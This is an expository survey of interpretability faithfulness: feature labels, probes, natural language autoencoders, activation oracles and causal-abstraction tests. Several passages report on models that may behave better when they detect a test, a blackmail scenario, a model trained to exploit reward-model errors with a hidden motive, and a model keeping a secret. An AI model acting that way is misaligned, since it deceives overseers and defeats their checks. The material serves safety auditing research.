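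Even the better labels don't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, it often worked out the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler methods for nearly full boards. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could also read the board from a one-layer model, but changing that information did not affect the model's moves the way it would if the model used it. "Mine" and "yours" therefore describe what a probe can read from the one-layer model, but not what determines its moves.

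### Which labels the five views favour

Some disagreements about labels are really disagreements about what a description has to match.

| What the description must match | The invented feature | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| the input | any label that is true of the photograph | either pair of labels |
| what the internal state represents | "canine in snow", if it also fits new photographs | "mine" and "yours", if a simple probe must be able to read them |
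| what changes the output | only the parts of the label whose removal changes the model's answer | either pair, for a change to one disc on a known turn |
| the steps of the computation | the label that predicts what later layers do with the feature | "mine" and "yours", because one rule for legal moves then serves both players |
| the difference-makers, with harmless distortions | a simpler label, if its errors don't matter for the purpose | either pair, depending on the purpose |

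The third row can favour a label that poorly describes when the feature fires. Suppose the invented feature makes the model answer "wolf", but only because later layers respond to the snow. "Canine in snow" would still describe when the feature fires, but "snow" would better explain the answer.

### Inputs that separate the labels

Once people agree on what a label must match, they can choose between candidates by testing inputs that fit some labels but not others. For the invented feature, they might add "canine on a white background" to the list of candidates and try four new photographs.

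| Photograph | "husky" | "animal" | "canine in snow" | "canine on a white background" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky on grass | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| wolf on white snow | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| cat on white snow | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| husky on a white sheet | fires | fires | silent | fires |

Each label predicts a different pattern, so the results could rule out at least three of the four, whereas more photographs of huskies on snow wouldn't rule out any.

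McCann proposes a similar test for features that fire on similar texts. A language model would compare texts on which only the first feature fires with texts on which only the second does. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. He has not run the test, which would need about 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection at the settings he suggests. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that using contrasting examples to write and choose labels for neurons in image models made the labels more specific and more faithful. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests published labels for Google's Gemma models by changing the language, script and wording of texts. If a label names a topic, the feature should still fire when the same content appears in another script.

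Garg analysed published probes that had been trained to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A classifier that saw only the wording of the statements was right 97% to 99% of the time, so the probes' success on those statements did not show whether they detected truth or wording. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. The published probes scored 97% on the same test, which favours the name "true" over any name based on the wording of number statements.

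For other probes, the data contained no such contrast. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's internal state with 94% to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these characteristics, and Garg found that a classifier using only the words scored 92% to 98%. The results therefore can't show whether the probes detect "an educated user" or "words that suggest an educated user". Telling the two apart would require conversations in which the user's choice of words doesn't match their education.

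The number of separating inputs matters too. In the invented set, the feature does not fire on any of the 20 huskies away from snow. If these photographs are a random sample, the feature might still fire on up to about 14% of such huskies, at 95% confidence. With only four photographs, the limit would be about 53%, and "husky" would remain a reasonable label. In the study of Boltz-1, two of the five labels whose context failed the check had this problem, because they rested on only four and seven firings within the named context. As with the frog, even a large sample shows only when a feature fires, not whether an unexpected firing is a mistake.

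## Whether a written description reports the model or the describer

A label for a feature is a few words long, and researchers can test it on new inputs. A verbaliser, a language model that turns another model's internal state into a written description, produces whole paragraphs. An auditor who reads them might learn that a model treats its user as a beginner, even if nobody had thought to train a probe for that. But a language model can also write fluently about details it has guessed. A description of the husky photograph could mention snow either because the verbaliser read "snow" from the internal state or because it recognised a husky and guessed that there was snow, since huskies often appear on it.

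### From an internal state to text and back

No one has a dataset of internal states paired with correct descriptions to train a verbaliser on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided needing such a dataset in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Their natural language autoencoder combines a verbaliser, which describes an internal state, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

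Each round of training has four steps.

1. The researchers run a text through the target model, the model they want to explain, and record its internal state at one token, about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. They insert this state into the verbaliser's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces its best guess at the original state.
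4. The researchers adjust both models to reduce the error.

The error is

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where h is the internal state, z is the description the verbaliser wrote for it, R(z) is the rebuilt state, and E is an average over many states. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely, and a penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point.

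The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target, but a plain copy writes nonsense when it receives an internal state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude read a text without access to any internal states and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the finished verbalisers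 still write in the style of Claude's summaries.

### Good reconstruction from false sentences

Suppose a verbaliser wrote "a wolf" whenever the state represented a husky and "a husky" whenever it represented a wolf. The reconstructor would learn the swap and could rebuild every state perfectly from false sentences. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that training rewards a description for containing enough information to identify the state, which a false description can also do.

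Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording probably didn't carry much hidden information. But these changes preserve meaning, so the swap of wolves and huskies would also pass the test. A warm start on sensible summaries makes a complete swap unlikely, but smaller falsehoods are harder to rule out.

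*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much better a state can be reconstructed from a true account than from a false one. Across 40 conversations, the true account gave a better reconstruction than an account of a different state in all 320 comparisons. It did better than fluent accounts that falsified one, two or four claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. Using an account of a different state increased the angular error by about 24 degrees, while using one with falsified claims increased it by 0.06 degrees.

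Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely states: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the remaining states point in opposite directions, so if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The same guess also has an average error of 2 without the description, so the verbaliser gains nothing by giving it.

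Much of the score may come from the input's wording. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it scored 0.64. An autoencoder whose verbaliser read the states at 12 positions scored about 0.8. An unreviewed forum report of July 2026, which Lek and colleagues also cite, gives a more extreme case. An autoencoder warm-started on deliberately implausible summaries scored 0.68, even though more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. One with an ordinary warm start scored 0.70.

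### Which claims were false

To find out how often descriptions are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that someone could check against the text and judged whether each was true, how specific it was and, if false, whether it was at least related to the text. The researchers found its judgments generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

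In the forum report on warm starts, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records falsely claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The description "Korean historical records" would have been true, although it would have left out much of the passage's content.

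The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both results held only on average, so reconstruction is an unreliable way to check any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar test that reverses a claim instead of deleting it.

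The researchers also described the states at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Repetition isn't independent confirmation, though, because the same verbaliser describes neighbouring states that probably resemble one another, and it could easily repeat an error.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims help reconstruction less than true ones. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description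 gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Lek and colleagues' measure is also strict, because the judge could count a claim as unsupported even when the verbaliser correctly reported something the target had added to the text, such as a rhyme it was going to use.

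Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that their results cover only claims about the input. Anyone can check a claim such as "the text mentions a king" against the text. The error rate for claims about the model's thinking, such as "the model suspects a trick", is unknown because there is nothing comparable to check them against.

### Testing claims about the model's thinking

The researchers' main example of such a claim is that the model is treating its situation as a test. This matters to safety engineers because a model may behave better when it detects a test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, described the model's state at each token, and counted the response as "aware" if any description mentioned a test or benchmark. They had no direct evidence of whether the model had concluded it was being tested, so they changed conditions that should make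 that conclusion more or less likely.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the descriptions |
|---|---|
| tests instead of real use | more than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for real programming sessions |
| the internal state, by adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" | mentions of tests rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
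| the prompt, rewritten to look more realistic | mentions fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the rate was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

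The first and third changes also alter the text, so a verbaliser could pass by recovering the gist of an exam question and knowing what exam questions look like. The second change is better evidence because it alters the internal state but not the prompt. Adding the direction shows only that the verbaliser detects the signal once it has been added. Subtracting it is stronger evidence, because the drop in mentions suggests that the signal was already in the original state.

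Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thought 20% of the cases were tests. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response.

They also edited descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and a description of the state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt states, they changed the model's own state h to

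h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have pushed the model towards that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and left the words "odd" and "even" alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its state. However, its behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

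These edits show that the reconstructor can turn a phrase into a change of state with roughly the effect the phrase suggests. They are weaker evidence that the original phrase was true, because a push towards "mouse" might have worked even if the model had not yet settled on "rabbit".

### A baseline that reads only the input

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examines whether a verbaliser needs the internal state. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a state into an ordinary language model, which then completes a prompt about it. LIT trains a model to answer questions about the states it receives. Researchers had tested both with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no internal states.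 The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline on some questions. With Llama 3, it scored 0.84 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.76 for the baseline. But on average, neither method gained anything from access to the internal states.

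The researchers then showed how a verbaliser could get such scores without reporting anything the target had worked out. They trained one model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's states and had another answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question and did worse on the two about athletes. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT does this, but it shows that good scores on these questions can't rule it out.

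### When the two models know different things

To separate information learned by the target model from information learned by the verbaliser, Li and colleagues invented people and trained target models on their biographies. In the first version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted the associations of their name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, the attributes were made up too, so no other model could have learned them. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes for Llama 3.

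| What the target had learned | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| attributes that fit the name | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| shuffled attributes | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For country of origin alone, LIT's score fell from 72% to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes. Patchscopes seems to hold up better, but it gives many answers to each question and is marked correct if any is right, so Li and colleagues attribute its successes on sports and games to lucky guesses. When the verbaliser read states from the target with shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was largely reporting what the name suggested.

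Li and colleagues next trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts too. With a new set of people and at most ten possible answers per question, LIT scored between 15% and 33%, and Patchscopes between 18% and 47%. They then gave these verbalisers states from a target that had not been trained on the made-up facts. A verbaliser that reported only information from the target would have scored zero, but LIT scored 12% to 45% and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses among ten options, but the made-up options could only have come from the verbaliser.

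The failures with made-up attributes are less conclusive. A probe trained on the target's states scored only 18% to 38%, so the states may not have held all the information in a readable form. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models and did not test natural language autoencoders.

An autoencoder's verbaliser normally starts as a copy of the target, so the two models start with the same knowledge. This avoids obvious mismatches but makes the source of a claim harder to trace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from fake documents describing an Oxford study. Anthropic reports that AI agents investigating the model identified this hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder,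 and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The autoencoder's training texts did not include the fake documents, yet some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so the name may have come from the internal state or from the verbaliser's own weights. An auditor looking for a hidden motive could accept either source, since both reflect what the model had learned. But someone who wanted to know whether the model was using the study at that moment would need to know which source the name came from.

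### Asking questions about an internal state

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that, like LIT, answers a researcher's questions about an internal state, but it is trained more broadly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples for each of four target models. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Activation Oracles*, reports the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks, such as uncovering a secret that a model had learned to keep.

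Researchers can use a question to ask about the exact property that matters, but the question can also help the oracle guess. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. A free description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about a brand name being easy to remember.

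*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that an oracle could also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that, the problem Li and colleagues raised. An answer may also be too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety questions in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the state may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a state contains from what an oracle can put into words.

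### Rewarding true claims

Several researchers have tried to reduce false claims by changing the training. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that models the whole range of states a description could fit, which removes the problem with opposite states. On their three open models, the descriptions remained about as useful for predicting the text, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%.

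Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge the descriptions' claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a university's Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained on the judge's ratings named no university and described a "likely university setting". A short phase of the same training at the end made claims about the text more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

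A preliminary, unreviewed forum report from July 2026 describes training with a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and reconstruction did not get worse (0.413 before and 0.419 after). The author used one model and counted only exact matches.

Rewards of this kind make descriptions more accurate about the input, which a reader can already see. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. Training a verbaliser this way might improve its descriptions of the text without making its reports of the model's thinking more accurate.

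### Questions that the text alone cannot answer

Better evidence would come from questions that nobody can answer from the input text. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model's states contain but that the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's states than when it read the text.

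This clear improvement over the input-only baseline has two possible explanations. Qwen3-8B's states may contain information that the model cannot express in words, or the verbaliser may have learned to detect such information during its warm start, which used summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a capable model could use. Training a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same summaries, with the text as input instead of the states, would help separate the two explanations.

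Questions about what the model would have done with a different prompt are harder to answer from the text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected such questions by editing real prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers also asked a strong language model to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better when given an autoencoder, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone.

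The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the researchers edited and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that better reconstruction of internal states did not always mean better reconstruction of behaviour. Descriptions without that causal link would be of little use to a supporter of the third view, that a description must name what changes the output, but they could still be faithful in the sense of reporting what a state represents.

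Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the cases in which autoencoders had helped Anthropic explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led Anthropic to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone, as it could in the other published cases.

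Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the target and the verbaliser would respond differently. A clean version of this test would train one copy of the target on documents in which a fictional woman, Alice, drinks tea, and another on documents in which she drinks coffee. Both copies would then process "Alice is thirsty", and a verbaliser with no access to either set of documents would describe their states.

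| Where the description comes from | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| the input text | no drink | no drink |
| the verbaliser's own knowledge | a guess | the same guess, on average |
| the target's internal state | tea | coffee |

The researchers should first check with a probe that the states distinguish tea from coffee, since otherwise even a perfect verbaliser would fail. The shuffled biographies came close to this test, and LIT mostly failed it. The test should also work on an autoencoder, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs seem to work on differently trained versions of the same model. If the descriptions changed with the drinks, the verbaliser would be reporting something from the target that neither the text nor its own knowledge could supply. To show that the target uses that information, the researchers would still have to change the state and see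 whether Alice orders something else.

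## How far a passed test of faithfulness can be trusted

A description that passes a test may still be wrong about inputs that the test left out. Another description may also pass the same test and score higher on a different measure of faithfulness. How far a pass can be trusted depends on which of these possibilities the researchers have ruled out.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to predict which bracket closes next in strings of 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "({}", for example, only the round bracket can close. The models made no errors on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and almost none on unfamiliar patterns. On more deeply nested strings they were right about 75% of the time.

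Each model had two layers. Roughly, the first computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used attention to find the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. In attention, a language model compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position, then takes most of its information from the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and checked whether the simplified model made the same predictions as the original.

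| Simplification | Familiar patterns | Unfamiliar patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the directions along which the lists vary most | nearly 100% agreement with as few as four directions | clearly worse agreement | clearly worse agreement |
| replace each list with the centre of a cluster of similar lists | good agreement | worse agreement | worse agreement |
| attend only to the best-fitting position | good agreement | good agreement | worse agreement, with the simplified model slightly more accurate than the original |

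The researchers computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. The strongest directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar strings. With eight directions, the simplified model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original's abilities.

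The description "it looks at the most recent unmatched bracket" literally implies that the model attends to a single position. It leaves out the small amount of attention that the model gives to other positions. This omission is harmless up to a depth of ten. In deeper strings, the other positions receive more attention, and the model can make a mistake even when it attends most to the right bracket. In those cases, the description wrongly predicts that the model will answer correctly.

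Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention unit at a time. On average, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not change noticeably on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and standard keywords. Simplifying one unit that seemed to copy earlier words reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

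These were small models with narrow tasks, and the researchers simplified only one part of each. They suggest that computing the simplification from more varied data would close some of the gaps. It might not close all of them, because a feature that varies little across the data can still matter on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers point to a similar problem in the study of the eye, where scientists had long tested the retina with simple bars and grids. Those tests could never have revealed that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

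A researcher can reply by limiting the claim. "It looks at the most recent unmatched bracket" remains a good description for strings nested up to ten deep, just as "it checks whether the pairs match" was faithful for zeros and ones. The limited claim is less useful to a safety engineer, who usually wants to know what a model will do in untested situations. Geiger and colleagues add that the problem gets worse with more powerful tools for locating concepts inside a network, because these can fit the peculiarities of the inputs used in the search.

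### A map that can make any algorithm pass

Before making an interchange intervention, a researcher has to decide which part of the network's state holds each variable. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a map from states to variables, adjusting it until the interventions produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this method can succeed for any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, if there is no limit on the map.

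Suppose, for example, that a network has memorised its answers to four photographs. A researcher claims that it detects "dog" and "outdoors" separately and answers "yes" when exactly one of them is true. She gives each of the network's four states a two-number code.

| Photograph | Code for the state | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog outdoors | 1, 1 | no |
| dog indoors | 2, 2 | yes |
| cat outdoors | 3, 3 | yes |
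| cat indoors | 4, 4 | no |

She reads a first number of 1 or 2 as "dog" and a second number of 1 or 3 as "outdoors". Then she replaces the first number in the code for the cat indoors with the first number from the dog outdoors. The result is 1, 4, which she reads as a dog indoors, so the algorithm predicts "yes".

No photograph produces the code 1, 4, so the researcher can assign it any unused state that makes the network answer "yes". She will normally find one, because a state is a list of numbers that can take endless values. She can fill in all 12 mixed codes the same way. The algorithm then passes every swap because she has built it into the map, although the network still only recalls memorised answers.

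The proof extends this trick to networks with many layers. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital pictures can, and that every layer gives different inputs different states. For each possible answer, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have room for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one number to spare in each layer.

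The earlier network that compares pairs of digits does not meet these conditions, because its first hidden layer gives the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 the same state. No map, however complicated, could recover from that layer whether the first digit equals the third, so the rival algorithm that compares those two digits would still fail. But Sutter and colleagues show that language models of the usual design almost certainly keep all inputs distinct before training, if we ignore computer rounding.

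### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. One experiment used a small network for the puzzle with two pairs, where guessing scores about 50%. With a linear map, the scores fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, but with a complicated nonlinear map they were nearly perfect in every layer. So the earlier evidence about where the network kept its comparisons depended on the kind of map. The most complicated map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

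The other main experiment used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was introduced first or second, then picks the other person. With nonlinear maps, it matched untrained models of every size on 100% of swaps. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though less well, even though they never learned to complete such sentences.

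The untrained models could not do the task, so the proof does not cover them, but the experiments show that the problem occurs in them too. Not every algorithm was easy to match. One that only copied the first object in the puzzle stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to extract the object. Geiger and colleagues see the difficulty as a sign of how contrived the necessary maps are.

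One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are much less able to implement an algorithm of their own. In the experiment with names, the linear map's score roughly followed the largest model's progress in learning the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. One reason to prefer linear maps, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that later layers can probably easily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. They knew of no case where anyone had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model.

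But a linear map is only a partial safeguard. Its score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that it too had partly learned the task. They compare the problem to the old dispute about how complex a probe should be allowed to be, which never produced an agreed limit. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to depend on the kind of system and task.

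Another reply is to judge a map by how well it generalises. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with other names. This is the better reply because it does not require knowing in advance how networks store concepts. A map that captures how the model tracks the order of names should still work with new names, provided the model itself can handle them, but there is no reason to expect this of a map that merely fits the training sentences.

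### Shared passes and dormant pathways

Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many algorithms can match the same network. This need not be a problem if the algorithms are compatible. Geiger and colleagues note that people commonly describe one computation at several levels of detail. For example, a programmer can truthfully say that a network learns by gradient descent, or name the particular version and its settings. But if two conflicting algorithms both pass the test, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other as the algorithm the network follows.

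A swap can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a classifier's state contains three numbers, u, v and w. The number u is 1 if the photograph shows snow and −1 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The number v is 0 for every photograph, although later layers would respond if it changed. The number w is 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and the classifier answers "wolf" when v + w is above 0.5.

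A researcher who knows none of this tests the direction u + v. She replaces the value of u + v with its value from a second photograph and leaves u − v unchanged.

| | u | v | w | v + w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base: husky on grass | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | husky |
| source: husky on snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wolf |
| base with u + v from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wolf |

The answer changes as she predicted, and the reverse swap works too. She might conclude that the classifier gets its information about snow from u + v, when that information comes from w. The swap used the correlation between u and snow to change v. Because v never changes on ordinary photographs, the route from v to the answer is a dormant pathway.

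In this example, swapping u and v separately would expose the mistake. Neither swap changes the answer, because later layers don't use u, and v is 0 in both photographs. Swapping w alone does change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its maps. Five of the reply's seven authors had developed distributed alignment search, the method under criticism, but they credit the criticism with advancing the field.

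The reply weakens the case for rejecting every explanation that meets the definition, but a single successful swap is still not conclusive. A researcher who tested only u + v in the three-number classifier would be misled even so. Evidence that the swapped numbers vary on ordinary inputs, and that later layers respond to that variation, would help rule out a dormant pathway.

### Measures that disagree

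Even with a fixed set of inputs and no map to choose, two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight measures for explanations that score each input feature or select the important ones. They do not cover explanations in terms of concepts, but a list of concepts with importances raises the same questions. They write each measure as

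faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(x, x′) ], with x′ drawn from ν

where e is an explanation of the model's output for input x. The first component, ν, determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with x. The second, ℓ, determines how to assess the model's response to each one. The third, A, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. Matton and colleagues' measure for language models used a correlation instead.

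Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three explanations of this score.

| Importances given to the four features | Average squared error for single removals (lower is better) | Fall in score when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall in score without the top two (higher is better) |
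|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes out best on each measure. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the score falls from 20 to 1 when only its top two features remain. The third explanation's top two features are the ones that matter least when removed one at a time. But removing both lowers the score by 19, because each largely makes up for the loss of the other.

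The measures in this example disagree, without any measurement error, because they test different things: what happens when one feature is removed, whether two features are enough, and how much the model loses without those two. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone says what the explanation claims. A list of important features could mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

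The main practical case is credit. A US lender that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

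The Shapley rule divides the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would miss two factors that are each enough to trigger the same penalty, just as single deletions missed the snow and the pale sky.

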